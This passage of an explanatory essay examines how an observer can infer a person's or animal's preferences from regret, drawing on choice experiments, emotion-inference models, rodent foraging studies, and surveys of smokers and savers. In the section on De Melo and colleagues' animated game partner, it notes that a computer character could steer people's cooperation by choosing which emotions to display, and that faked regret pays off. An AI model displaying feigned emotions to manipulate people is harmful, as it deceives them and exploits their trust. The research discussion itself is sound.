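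Fatigue and inattention are harder to rule out. Participants at Osnabrück made 30 choices, in random order, before seeing the two important ones again. A person might have chosen carelessly the first time and differently when the screen showed her only two problems. She would then have corrected a real mistake, but not because of the argument. She might also have grown tired of the gambles and picked something else. Everyone read an argument before choosing again, so there was no control group to measure how often people change their answers without one. Only 2 of the 87 who had obeyed the principle switched to the pattern nobody had recommended, which suggests that random switching was fairly rare.

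In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that the mistakes they identified were correlated with response times and measures of cognition. These correlations are useful because they connect the retractions to evidence other than what people say about them. They are weaker evidence about preferences, since a person who thinks slowly or struggles with probabilities may also want different things from gambles.

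The most difficult possibility is that an argument gives someone a new goal instead of showing her that her choice didn't serve the goals she had. Someone who had never cared about certainty might begin to value it after reading Allais's defence. At Osnabrück, the Allais paradox appeared as a systematic pattern only after the arguments. The arguments may have revealed a preference that careless choices had hidden, or they may have created one. The observer sees the same two answers either way, so the observer must assume that the later answer reveals what the person wanted all along.

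People may want to avoid regret itself. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* suggests that people may violate the axioms because they perceive probabilities unclearly or because of true preferences, such as a preference for avoiding regret. The experiment uses Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach and varies how clearly people can see which prizes of the two gambles go together. People who revise their choices to fit the axiom count as having made a mistake.

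If one draw determines what both options in the ticket table would have paid, tickets 26–100 can't cause regret, and the possible regrets on tickets 1–25 are the same in both problems. Under Loomes and Sugden's formula, fear of regret then can't explain the Allais pattern. If each option has its own draw, someone can win nothing in problem 2 and learn that the other option would have paid $300, so the possible regrets differ between the problems. The Allais pattern can then be a sensible way of avoiding regret. An observer therefore has to know how a person imagined the draws to judge whether she contradicted herself.

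### Gilboa's test

In 2010, the economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed that a choice is irrational for a person if she is embarrassed by it once someone has analysed it for her. To test this, an observer has to show her the choice, explain the supposed mistake and see whether she regrets it, because watching what she chooses isn't enough. If she understands the objection and would still do the same again, the choice is rational for her, even if it violates axioms of decision theory.

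The proposal is attractive for preference inference because it elicits decision regret in a fairly pure form. Nobody has won or lost anything yet, and the analysis directs the person's attention to how she decided. The proposal also allows people to disagree about what is rational. By this test, Savage's first answers in Paris were irrational because he regretted them, but the same answers from Allais would not have been. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments that have taken up Gilboa's call. It notes that if people keep breaking the axioms intentionally and regard this as rational, expected utility theory may not be an adequate standard.

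But a person may be unembarrassed because she didn't follow the explanation. Gilboa describes someone who persists in the Allais paradox for this reason, and whose choice therefore counts as rational. This is odd, since a clearer explanation could make the same choice irrational. Calling the choice rational can be defended as a practical rule, because there is little point in telling someone she is irrational if she can't use the information. For an observer who wants to know what she prefers, though, her failure to understand isn't evidence that she chose well.

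The test also depends on which analysis the person hears. After reading one side of the debate, 33 people at Osnabrück gave up choices that obeyed the sure-thing principle. If switching is a sign of embarrassment, their original choices were irrational by this test. If they had read Savage's argument instead, most would presumably have kept those choices, which would then have been rational. Giving everyone both arguments would be fairer, but the result could still depend on how well each argument was written.

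People are embarrassed by more than their mistakes. A man who spends the evening watching a bad reality show may blush when a friend asks about it, even though he enjoyed it more than anything else he could have done. A person may also feel no shame about a habit that makes her miserable if everyone she knows has it. Telling people that the analysis is private would remove some of the social pressure, but they may apply the same standards to themselves. An observer who uses embarrassment as evidence of preferences has to assume that people are embarrassed about failing to get what they want. This is a normative assumption, like Armstrong's assumption about regret.

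Even a sincere and well-informed admission of error may not identify which choice was wrong. Suppose a woman chose safe in problem 1 and risky in problem 2, and now agrees that this makes no sense. Her choices together violate the sure-thing principle, but she could satisfy it by choosing either safe twice or risky twice. Similarly, an advertiser who wastes money by alternating between two bids doesn't reveal what a click is worth to her. To learn how much risk the woman wants to take, the observer has to let her choose again and see which answer she changes.

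## Experiments: reading another agent's goals from its regret

Gilboa's test only works with someone who will listen to an explanation and then say honestly whether she is embarrassed. An observer often has much less evidence, such as a pained expression. Psychologists have studied what people infer from such expressions, and neuroscientists have searched for signs of regret in animals, which can't answer questions.

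### A partner who regrets cooperating

In *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making* (De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, 2014), 40 people played a prisoner's dilemma against Ethan, a computer character with an animated face. In each of 25 rounds, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the other player got 2.

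Ethan always defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move. With one group of participants, he looked joyful when both players had cooperated and regretful when he had exploited them by defecting while they cooperated. With the other group, he looked joyful when he had exploited them and regretful when both had cooperated. His face was otherwise neutral. The first group cooperated in 45% of rounds and the second in 24%.

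Ethan chose his moves by the same rule in both conditions, so an observer could not have inferred his goal from it. Participants seem to have relied on his face, which means they assumed his regret was sincere.

In a second experiment, 926 people imagined one round with Ethan, saw his reaction and rated from 1 to 7 how likely he was to cooperate next. Some saw a regretful face, while others read the words "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it".

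| What had just happened | No reaction | Regretful face | Regret in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan exploited the participant | 3.21 | 4.63 | 5.02 |
| Both cooperated | 3.98 | 2.90 | 2.44 |

The words contain two claims, that Ethan dislikes the result and that he blames himself. In a later experiment, 1,256 people rated how true they thought each claim was and how likely he was to cooperate. De Melo and colleagues then estimated how much each impression changed people's expectations of cooperation, compared with a neutral face.

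| What had just happened | Ethan's own move | Change through perceived dislike | Change through perceived self-blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan exploited the participant | Defected | +0.37 | +0.68 |
| Both defected | Defected | −0.11 (not significant) | +0.50 |
| The participant exploited Ethan | Cooperated | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.27 |
| Both cooperated | Cooperated | −0.64 | −0.18 (not significant) |

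If Ethan had defected, people expected more cooperation from him when he seemed to blame himself, and if he had cooperated, they expected less. They seem to have taken his regret to be about his move, and expected him to do the opposite next time. Dislike of the result mattered more than self-blame only after mutual cooperation. Someone unhappy with 5 points each presumably wanted the 7.

This breakdown relies on correlations between answers that the same people gave about the same video. But when another 426 people read the corresponding statements instead of seeing a face, their expectations followed a similar pattern.

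Even if people read Ethan's regret correctly, they learn only which move he now prefers. If he regrets exploiting someone, he may care about fairness, or he may want more points and fear retaliation. Many reward functions would fit his regret, as in the film example, where low regret revealed only the viewer's best choice.

The experiments also can't show that people read regret correctly, because Ethan had no goals. In the first experiment, he showed emotion only after rounds in which the participant had cooperated, so he always cooperated next, whatever emotion he showed. Anyone who took his regret over cooperating as a warning that he would defect was wrong, and could lose points by acting on it. Cooperating in every round earned 122 points, compared with 100 for defecting in every round.

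A real opponent might also fake regret. Looking regretful after exploiting someone raised the expected chance of cooperation by 1.4 points on the scale, and Ethan lost nothing by it, so a player who plans to exploit the same person again has a good reason to look sorry. De Melo and colleagues mention that a computer could influence how much people cooperate by choosing which emotions to display.

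### From an emotion back to a belief and a desire

De Melo and colleagues explain their results with appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how people evaluate events. In their version, a person feels regret when an event goes against her goals and she holds herself responsible. An observer can reverse this reasoning. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2019), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, write the reversal as an application of Bayes' rule:

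P(belief, desire | emotion, outcome) ∝ P(emotion | belief, desire, outcome) × P(belief, desire).

The first factor on the right is how likely each combination of belief and desire is to produce the emotion after that outcome. This factor is the normative assumption because it connects what people feel with what they want.

First, though, the observer has to identify the emotion. When 29 people rated Ethan's regretful face on a seven-point scale, they gave it 3.97 for regret and 3.59 for sadness, so the situation has to do some of the work. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* (2024) gives a formula for combining the two:

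P(emotion | situation, face) ∝ P(emotion | situation) × P(emotion | face) / P(emotion).

Suppose the face alone is equally likely to mean regret or sadness, and the two emotions are equally common overall. If people who have just exploited someone are three times as likely to feel regret as sadness, the odds that the face means regret are 3 to 1. But that factor of three depends on what the observer thinks such people want. He would be using an assumption about Ethan's goals to recognise the regret, and then using the regret to infer those goals. The study found that people combine faces and situations only to a limited extent, which varies with the emotion and the person.

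Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested whether people can infer an agent's beliefs and desires together. They varied whether the agent wanted the outcome and whether she expected it. She caused the outcome in two of the four experiments and only watched it happen in the other two. Participants saw her reaction to the actual outcome, and in some experiments also her earlier reaction to the outcome she expected.

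The earlier reaction is useful because it comes before luck affects the result. Someone who looks unhappy both while she waits and when the result arrives probably expected the result and didn't want it. If she looks happy while she waits but unhappy afterwards, she probably expected something better.

Participants could tell what the agent wanted in all four experiments, but whether they could tell what she believed depended on the evidence. When the agent had caused the outcome by an action that was improbable given her beliefs and desires, participants failed to recover her beliefs even after seeing both reactions. Wu and colleagues' Bayesian model reproduced these judgements, including the failures, with correlations of at least 0.95.

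When a partly irrational agent makes a mistake, we would expect her action to be improbable. Under the model's principle of rational action, agents do what would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. Suppose an observer knows that the lottery player cares only about money, but not whether she knows the odds. The player buys a ticket and looks unhappy before the draw. The figures below are invented.

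| | Chance of looking unhappy before the draw | Chance of buying, if people rarely act against their interests | Chance of buying, if people often act on impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Overrates her chances | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose the two beliefs were equally likely beforehand. An observer who thinks that people rarely act against their interests would then put the probability that she knew the odds at (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.9), or 15%. Her unhappy face is strong evidence that she knew, but it doesn't outweigh his confidence that people rarely buy a ticket they know is bad. An observer who allows for impulses would put the probability at 73%. If she did know the ticket was bad when she bought it, the first observer would see her regret and still conclude that she probably hadn't known.

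People recovered desires even from improbable actions, which is encouraging because preference inference aims to recover desires. Children also learn to infer desires before beliefs. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which 18-month-olds used an adult's emotional reactions to work out that she liked a food they didn't like, whereas even six-year-olds rarely mention beliefs when they explain someone's emotions. But an observer who knows what the lottery player wants and not what she believed can't tell whether to correct her beliefs about the lottery or help her resist buying a ticket.

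### What a game-show player expected, got and could have had

*Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) presents a more detailed model for the British game show *Golden Balls*. At the end of the show, two players each secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the pot, and if both steal, they get nothing. If only one steals, that player takes everything. Pots in the study ranged from $2 to $207,365.

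The model runs from actions to emotions, in three stages.

1. *Infer what the player wants and believes from her choice.* A player may care about money, about not getting less than the other player and about not getting more. She may also care what the audience concludes about each of these preferences. Each gets a weight between 0 and 1, and she has a belief about whether the other player will split. The model simulates the choices of many players with different weights and beliefs, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them probably made the choice the observer saw.
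2. *Compare the result with what she expected and with what might have been.*
3. *Turn the comparisons into emotions.* Houlihan and colleagues asked 554 people to predict how strongly players would feel each of 20 emotions, including regret, then fitted a formula for each emotion to these predictions.

The second stage is easiest to follow with money alone. Suppose a woman chooses to split when the pot is $100,000 and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player will split. Her expected winnings are 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000.

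| | The other player splits | The other player steals |
|---|---|---|
| What she got | $50,000 | $0 |
| What she got, minus what she expected | $10,000 | −$40,000 |
| Change if the other player had chosen differently, times how likely she thought that was | −$50,000 × 0.2 = −$10,000 | $50,000 × 0.8 = $40,000 |
| Change if she had chosen differently, times how likely she would have been to do so | $50,000 × q | $0 |

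The number q is the probability that she would have stolen if she had known the other player would split. The model calculates it from her inferred preferences, so it is small for a woman who cares a lot about fairness. Because q depends on what the other player actually did, the last row uses hindsight and describes outcome regret. The table doesn't measure whether splitting was wise given what she believed. The full model compresses large sums with a logarithm and makes similar comparisons for fairness and reputation, which gives 19 numbers for each simulated player.

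If players cared only about money, the only one with a reason for regret would be the player who splits with someone who also splits, because she could have had twice as much. People expected such players to feel relief and gratitude. They expected more regret when both players stole than when a player split and the other stole, although a player whose opponent steals gets nothing whatever she chooses. In the fitted formula for regret, the weight on the money she could have gained by choosing differently is zero. The largest weight is on her reputation, specifically how much the audience will think she cares about money. The fitting method pushes small weights to zero, so people may still give the money some weight. But an observer who calculated regret from money alone would expect it from the wrong players.

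Houlihan and colleagues tested the model on predictions from another 1,512 people, who saw a photograph of each player and a line about his or her career. They measured agreement with a coefficient that equals 1 when the model and the people give identical ratings.

| Model | Agreement on all emotion ratings | Agreement on how a particular player's emotions differ from a typical player's |
|---|---|---|
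| Full model | 0.854 | 0.439 |
| No inference from the player's choice | 0.762 | 0.089 |
| Money only | 0.663 | 0.116 |

The second column of figures matters more for reading preferences from emotions, because an emotion that anyone would feel after a given result reveals little about this player. People did expect players to differ. For example, they thought a software engineer minded being taken advantage of more than a city councillor did, so they expected him to feel more envy when he split and the other player stole. The full model captured some of these differences, and the simpler ones captured hardly any. But the model without any inference from choices still reached 0.762 overall, which suggests that what people expect a player to feel depends much more on what happened than on who the player is. An observer who sees the emotion may therefore learn mostly what he already knew from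 the result.

The model represents mistakes only as random noise, and a single number, like Ghosal and colleagues' β, sets the amount of noise. It has no way to represent an impulse or a tendency to misjudge other people. If a man who cares about fairness panics and steals, the model treats the theft as evidence that he cares about money more than fairness, then predicts the feelings of someone like that. It doesn't use his actual feelings to correct the first inference. An observer could do this by reversing the model, and strong regret would then favour the explanation that he wanted to be fair. The observer would still have to attribute the theft to noise, or to the man's belief that the other player was going to steal.

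Houlihan and colleagues say they wanted to describe how people think about emotions, not to test whether people are right, so they compared the model with observers' predictions rather than with what players felt. A more recent proposal, *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (2025), models how people infer preferences. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they use a player's moves and expressions to infer how he weighs other people's payoffs against his own. This model too assumes that the player decides rationally given those weights.

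### Rats that skip a good offer

Rats can't tell an experimenter that they feel regret, but they also don't fake it. Steiner and Redish (2014) looked for regret in hungry rats with a task called Restaurant Row. A rat runs past a series of feeding sites with limited time to collect food. At each site it learns how long the wait would be, then either waits or moves on. Over many trials, the experimenters find the longest wait the rat will usually accept at each site and treat this threshold as its preference.

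Suppose a rat's threshold is 18 seconds at every site. If it skips a 5-second wait, it has made a mistake by its own standard, because it turned down food that required much less waiting than it usually accepts. If the next site requires a 28-second wait, the rat is in the situation that Steiner and Redish counted as regret. A rat that reaches the same 28-second wait without having made a mistake is only disappointed.

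| | The next offer is poor | The next offer is good |
|---|---|---|
| The rat skipped a good offer | Regret | A mistake, but no bad result |
| The rat made no mistake | Disappointment | Neither |

Baron and Hershey kept the decision the same and varied the result. The two cells on the left instead have the same poor offer and differ only in the earlier decision, so a reaction to the offer itself should appear in both.

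A rat can reach a poor offer without making a mistake, either by first accepting a good offer and waiting for the food, or by turning down another poor offer. Both cases are useful comparisons with a rat that mistakenly skipped a good offer. A rat that has just eaten is less hungry than one that skipped its food, so hunger rather than regret might explain a difference in their behaviour. A rat that correctly turned down a poor offer has also gone without food, so the second comparison helps control for hunger.

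*Mice learn to avoid regret* (Sweis, Thomas and Redish, 2018) reports that in the earlier study, rats that made a mistake and then met a worse offer looked back at the site they had skipped and changed their next decisions in ways that made up for lost time. Meanwhile, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, represented the missed opportunity. *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* adds that the rats were more likely to accept the poor offer than in the two control situations, and spent less time eating the food.

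These signs could help explain choices that are ambiguous on their own. A rat that skips a 5-second wait may have had a lapse, or it may have been tired of that flavour just then. A rat that was tired of the flavour would have no reason to look back, so looking back is some evidence that the rat wanted the food all along.

The comparison doesn't show that rats respond to the mistake alone, since the poor offer may be what reminds them of it. An experimenter could test this by also looking at the top right cell, where a rat makes the same mistake but then gets a good offer. By the rat's threshold, skipping the 5-second wait is equally bad in both cases.

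The signs of regret may also not carry over to other species. In a virtual version of the task, with films and sweets as rewards, people who had skipped a good offer and then met a poor one were less likely to accept the poor offer than in the control situations, whereas rats had been more likely to accept it. The difference may come from the species or from the task, but an observer who had learned the signs of regret from rats would interpret this one the wrong way round in people.

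### Mice with two thresholds

In the rat study, mistakes were too rare to show whether the animals learned from them. Sweis and colleagues trained 31 mice on a new version of the task for 70 days in a row. Each mouse had an hour a day to earn all its food from four "restaurants", each with its own flavour. A tone signalled how long the wait would be. The mouse could then skip the offer or enter a separate waiting area, where the countdown began. It could still leave before the food came.

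All waits lasted 1 second at first. From day 18 they ranged from 1 to 30 seconds, and the mice began to accept nearly every offer and then give up partway through the wait. They had in effect two thresholds, one for entering, which rose to about 30 seconds, and a significantly lower one for actually waiting.

Sweis and colleagues measure mistakes against the waiting threshold. They define the value of an offer as the threshold minus the length of the wait, and the value of staying during a countdown as the threshold minus the time left. Suppose a mouse enters for any wait up to 30 seconds but usually stays only for waits up to 12 seconds, and it enters for a 20-second wait.

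| | Judged by the waiting threshold (12 s) | Judged by the entering threshold (30 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Entering for a 20-second wait | 12 − 20 = −8, a mistake | 30 − 20 = 10, a good choice |
| Leaving with 15 seconds to go | 12 − 15 = −3, a sensible correction | 30 − 15 = 15, a mistake |
| Leaving with 10 seconds to go | 12 − 10 = 2, a mistake | 30 − 10 = 20, a mistake |

The mouse's choices don't determine which column is right, so choosing one requires a normative assumption. The waiting threshold seems the better guide, because it reflects what the mouse does once it is waiting. But a person who signs up for a course and drops out in the second week may have been right to sign up and wrong to leave.

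The mice's later behavior provides some support for the first column. After they changed their minds and left, their willingness to wait, decision speed and eating speed all changed, as if to make up for the lost effort. Sweis and colleagues interpret this as regret about having entered. It would be harder to interpret as regret about having left, unless the mice were making up for the food they had just abandoned.

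The mice's long-term learning supports the same conclusion. In the first two weeks with waits of up to 30 seconds, they restored their food intake to its earlier level by running more laps and abandoning bad waits sooner. Later they began to deliberate before entering, so they changed their minds much less often afterward. This did not get them food any faster, so Sweis and colleagues conclude that the mice were learning to avoid regret. That is reasonable, but the mice might have disliked wasted waiting, or the running that went with it, without comparing it with anything they could have done instead.

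Both rodent studies need an estimate of what an animal wants before they can detect its regret. They infer this from its usual choices, assuming that it is rational apart from random errors, so only a departure from its habits can count as a mistake. An animal that always waited too long for its favourite flavour would seem to have a high threshold for it, much as Nisan and Noti's persistent overbidders would seem to value clicks highly.

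An observer could partly avoid this circularity by using regret to choose between thresholds. Suppose he isn't sure whether a rat's threshold for some flavour is 12 or 20 seconds. The rat skips a 15-second wait and then meets a 28-second one. Skipping was a mistake if its threshold is 20 seconds, but not if it is 12. If rats look back after 60% of mistakes and 20% of correct skips, and this one looks back, the odds that its threshold is 20 rather than 12 triple. To estimate the 60% figure, he would need skips that would be mistakes at any plausible threshold, such as skipping a 1-second wait for a favourite flavour, and he would still have to assume that a hungry rat wants to eat.

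## Surveys: regret among smokers, savers and patients

Researchers have asked many thousands of people whether they regret smoking, saving too little or agreeing to an operation, and some have used the answers to infer what those people really wanted. But people usually answer these surveys years after the decision. By then they may have learned something, come to want different things or grown attached to the life they got, so their regret may no longer match what they wanted when they chose.

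### Nine smokers in ten

In late 2002, interviewers telephoned more than 8,000 adult smokers in Canada, the US, the UK and Australia and asked how far they agreed with the statement "If you had to do it over again ...". About 90% agreed or strongly agreed, and the figure was similar in all four countries. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues, who reported the result in *The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (2004), thought it cast doubt on the view that people who start smoking and continue are doing what is best for themselves.

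Most later figures are high too. *Most regret ever starting smoking* (Cancer Research UK, 2012) reports that 85% of 1,746 current and former smokers in Britain regretted starting. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke* (Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues, 2017) reports regret in only 71.5% of smokers in a 2014 US survey, but that survey asked "would you start?" and offered "don't know" as an answer. About 21% chose "don't know" and only 8% said they would start again, so about 90% of the smokers who gave a definite answer regretted starting, as in 2002.

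Regret also begins early. According to ASH's *Most Young Smokers Wish They Had Never Started* (2026), 69% of smokers aged 11 to 17 in Great Britain would not have started if they could go back in time. ASH is a campaigning charity, and its sample of only 163 young smokers gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Even so, most of them seem to have regretted smoking long before it could have made them seriously ill.

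In the four-country survey, regret was more common among smokers who felt addicted, had tried to quit more often or worried about their health. It was also more common among those who thought that society disapproved of smoking. Some of them may have expressed regret because they thought the interviewer wanted to hear it. But regret is also associated with other signs of dissatisfaction. In *Factors Associated with Quit Intentions among Adult Smokers in South Korea*, which uses a 2020 survey, regret about starting to smoke was one of eight factors associated with an intention to quit.

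The bigger difficulty is that "If you had to do it over again" leaves unclear what the smoker should imagine knowing. She might imagine being fifteen again with only the knowledge she had then, or being fifteen with everything she has learned since, including that smoking would give her a cough. Her answer reports decision regret only if she imagines the first.

### What regret is worth to a regulator

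US agencies have to estimate the costs and benefits of any major new rule. A rule that gets people to smoke less improves their health but takes away whatever they enjoyed about smoking. Economists call the value of that enjoyment, minus what the smoker paid for it, consumer surplus. If smokers choose well, the lost enjoyment must be worth more to them than the health they gain, or they would already have cut down. But the loss may be small if smoking is a mistake.

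Levy, Norton and Smith (2016), in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describe how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accounted for smokers' lost enjoyment. In 2010 it proposed graphic warnings on cigarette packs and halved its estimate of the health benefits to allow for this loss. Anti-smoking groups and an economist hired by the tobacco industry both attacked the 50% reduction as unsupported. In the final rule, the FDA estimated that lost enjoyment would cancel between 10% and 93% of smokers' health gains.

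The economists Frank Chaloupka, Jonathan Gruber and Kenneth Warner argued that the FDA should subtract nothing for lost pleasure. According to HealthDay's *'Lost pleasure'* (2014), they argued that most smokers start in adolescence or young adulthood without fully understanding the risks, continue for immediate gratification and later regret it, and that many don't find smoking pleasurable. All three also joined a larger group of prominent economists who reviewed the warning-label rule and concluded that the FDA had substantially underestimated its net benefits (Acemoglu, Gruber and colleagues, 2014, *An evaluation of the FDA's analysis of the costs and benefits*). Gruber's criticism carried some weight because the FDA had cited his own model of addiction.

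On the other side, Ashley, Nardinelli and Lavaty (2015), in *Estimating the Benefits of Public Health Policies that Reduce Harmful Consumption*, point out that published estimates of the health benefits of anti-smoking policies are up to 900 times higher than estimates based on what people would pay. They think analysts who leave out what smokers lose overstate the benefit to smokers. W. Kip Viscusi, whom tobacco companies paid for his comments to the FDA, argued that smokers know the risks and may even overestimate them. The economist Lemieux complained that the FDA had tampered with consumer surplus to justify its rule.

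A model that Levy and colleagues borrow from environmental economics shows what regret can contribute to this argument. Let b be the amount by which a smoker overvalues a pack of cigarettes, for whatever reason. Suppose a tax of t per pack makes her give up some packs. At the time, she thinks these packs are worth between 0 and t more than their old price, or t/2 on average if her demand is a straight line. But she overvalues each of them by b, so giving one up makes her better off by

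b − t/2

on average. Suppose that each pack does harm worth 10 to her health, and the tax is 1.

| Share of the harm she ignores when buying | b | Gain per pack given up | Share of the health gain cancelled by lost enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9.50 | 5% |
| Half | 5 | 4.50 | 55% |
| None | 0 | −0.50 | 105% |

In this example, the FDA's range of 10% to 93% covers everyone from a smoker who ignores 95% of the harm to one who ignores 12%. Regret suggests that b is above 0, but smokers in either of the first two rows could sincerely say they wouldn't start again. The survey counts people who regret smoking but doesn't measure how much each overvalues a pack. So Chaloupka and his co-authors can use it to argue that smokers don't choose as carefully as economic theory assumes, but not to show that the lost enjoyment is worth nothing.

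### Sorry to have started, unwilling to stop

The smokers in these surveys regret starting, but much of the dispute concerns people who already smoke and might stop. Cutler, Jessup and colleagues (2015), in *Valuing Utility Offsets to Regulations Affecting Addictive or Habitual Goods*, treat starting and continuing as separate decisions. They distinguish people who start and continue rationally, people who become addicted by accident but then decide rationally how much to smoke, and people who start by accident and continue by mistake. They take near-universal regret as a sign that few smokers belong to the first group. Regret can't distinguish the other two groups, because a smoker in either would wish she had never started.

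A simplified version of their model shows why a smoker can regret starting and still have good reason to be reluctant to stop. Suppose that each cigarette a woman smokes today raises her mood by 1, and each cigarette in her established daily habit lowers it by 1. If she smokes 10 a day, her mood is 10 − 10 = 0, the same as if she had never started, but she has spent money and damaged her health. If she stops, her mood falls to −10 until the habit fades.

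Cutler and colleagues therefore disagree with Chaloupka and his co-authors about people who already smoke. These smokers may lose something by quitting, even if they wish they had never started, because smoking has changed what they want. To estimate the loss, Cutler and colleagues take the smokers who seem most likely to be choosing well and apply their valuation of smoking to everyone else. These are either smokers who aren't dependent on nicotine or those aged 30 to 45 with a college degree. The loss cancels about 20–25% of the health gains for people who keep missing cigarettes after they quit, and none of the gains for people whom a rule dissuades from ever starting.

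This answer is more useful than an all-or-nothing one, but it replaces one normative assumption with another. A graduate who smokes at parties and a nurse on her third night shift may get different things from a cigarette, even if neither makes a mistake.

The FDA later avoided the problem. Courts had blocked the warnings in 2012 because it hadn't shown that they would reduce smoking. For a new version of the warnings, the FDA's *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020) calculates only that the benefits would cover the costs if the information were worth about one cent per pack.

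### What smokers have learned since

Someone can regret smoking even if her choice was reasonable given what she believed. Levy and colleagues describe a model by Orphanides and Zervos in which people differ in how easily they become addicted and learn their own susceptibility only by smoking. They all act rationally on their beliefs, but some become addicted before they discover that those beliefs were wrong.

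As an invented example, suppose that trying cigarettes is worth 10 to someone who doesn't become addicted and −30 to someone who does, and that one person in five becomes addicted. Trying is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so it is a sound gamble. But a survey of current smokers reaches mainly people who became addicted. Nearly all of them would say that they wouldn't start again, although none of them made a mistake given the odds. In a survey of everyone who had ever tried a cigarette, a much smaller share would say this.

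The real odds are worse. ASH cites research finding that about two-thirds of people who try smoking go on to smoke regularly. With that figure, trying would be worth about −17 on average, so anybody who knew the odds and shared these values would refuse. Most beginners seem not to know the odds. Cutler and colleagues mention a study of US high-school students who smoked every day, in which 55% expected not to be smoking five years later. Only 24% of those students had quit by then.

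Smokers have probably learned less about disease, since Levy and colleagues conclude that most people know the health risks but may underestimate how hard it is to quit. Some do seem to learn from illness. *Smokers disillusioned and over-optimistic about quitting* (innovations-report) describes a survey of 893 British smokers in which regret was highest, at 90%, among those aged 45 to 64. The researchers suggested that people of that age start to notice smoking-related diseases in themselves and their friends. But over 80% of the whole sample regretted starting, so noticing these diseases can explain only a small part of the total regret.

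The objection that people have learned something since they chose has some force, but their regret is still useful evidence. If a smoker says that she wouldn't have started had she known how hard it was to stop, she tells the observer that she valued the cigarettes less than the freedom to give them up. Her regret is evidence about her reward function and of an error in her beliefs, but not of weak will. To use it, the observer has to find out which fact she was missing.

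More than half of the smokers in the 2014 survey said that when they started, they hadn't thought about how long they would continue. Those who remembered starting without much thought had 2.8 times the odds of regretting it, compared with those who remembered thinking about it a lot. Decision justification theory would predict this, since people blame themselves more for decisions they can't justify. However, these smokers were recalling their state of mind many years later, and those who regret starting may find it easier to believe that they never really chose to smoke.

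### What smokers no longer want

A fifteen-year-old may smoke to look older, fit in or annoy her parents, and Cutler and colleagues note that these reasons matter much less to adults. At forty, she may no longer value the admiration that smoking won her. Her regret then shows that smoking was a poor choice by her present reward function, but it doesn't prove that it was a poor choice by the one she had at fifteen. An observer faces the same difficulty with White's ambitious man, who wishes he cared less about work.

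The ASH figure limits how far changing preferences can explain smokers' regret. If people regretted smoking only because they had grown up, we would expect little regret at 16. It seems more likely that many young smokers never wanted a lasting habit than that their preferences changed so quickly.

Addiction changes people's wants in the opposite direction, by making the next cigarette more valuable, so it can't easily explain regret at starting. But it affects which wants the observer should count when a smoker decides whether to stop. Gruber and Kőszegi, whose model lets smokers give extra weight to the present, judge smokers' welfare by their long-run preferences. Bernheim and Rangel use the preferences people have in a "cold" state, when nothing around them is prompting them to smoke. Both choices are normative assumptions. Levy and colleagues find no empirical test that clearly separates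 smokers who are rational from those who are not.

### People who wish they had saved more

If regret mainly reflected weak will, procrastinators should regret their saving decisions more than other people do. Börsch-Supan, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Saving Regret*, using a survey of Americans aged 60 to 79. They defined saving regret as wishing one had saved more earlier in life. About 58% of respondents felt it, according to the later version, *Saving regret and procrastination* (2023). It was less common among married, older, healthier and wealthier people, which suggests that the answers weren't just noise.

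But people with traits associated with procrastination regretted their saving about as often as everyone else. In the 2018 analysis, unemployment, poor health and divorce explained much more of the variation in regret than procrastination and other psychological traits did. *Self-assessed Life-Cycle Saving Behavior in the U.S. and Singapore* (Rohwedder, Hurd and Börsch-Supan, 2026) found that about half of the people aged 60 to 74 wished they had saved more, and that economic shocks again mattered while procrastination hardly did. Regret was more common in the US, where more people had suffered such shocks. Singapore makes people save for retirement, housing and health care, which seems to reduce the long-term financial damage from shocks.

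The comparison suggests that many of the older people who regret saving too little were unlucky rather than lacking in self-control. An economist who knew only that half of older people had this regret might have concluded that they all lacked self-control. Suppose that saving an extra sum reduces a woman's enjoyment by 10 when she is young. The money will be worth 5 to her later if she keeps her job, and 20 if she loses it.

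| Chance of losing the job | Average value of the extra savings | Decision regret from not saving | Outcome regret if she loses the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 11 | 1 | 10 |

A woman with a 20% chance of losing her job is right not to save, but if she loses it, she will feel outcome regret and wish she had saved. If the chance is 40%, not saving is a mistake, yet a survey would still find most of the regret among people who had lost their jobs. So the finding that shocks explain regret doesn't show that people had saved enough. If those who lost their jobs had thought the chance was 20% when it was 40%, they were both unlucky and wrong about the risk. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what people had expected.

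The weak link between saving regret and procrastination is also limited as evidence. Someone who puts off saving may not describe herself as a procrastinator on a questionnaire, or may not blame herself for the delay, and a badly measured trait tends to look unimportant. Job losses and divorces were easier to measure, so a fair comparison with procrastination would need a better record of how people actually behaved.

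In *Financial Regret at Older Ages and Longevity Awareness* (2022), Abigail Hurwitz and Olivia Mitchell gave a random selection of older Americans objective information about their chances of living to various ages. Those who received it were more likely to express regret about some earlier financial decisions, such as not having bought insurance for old age. The information couldn't have changed those decisions or how they had turned out so far, so it must have changed how people judged them.

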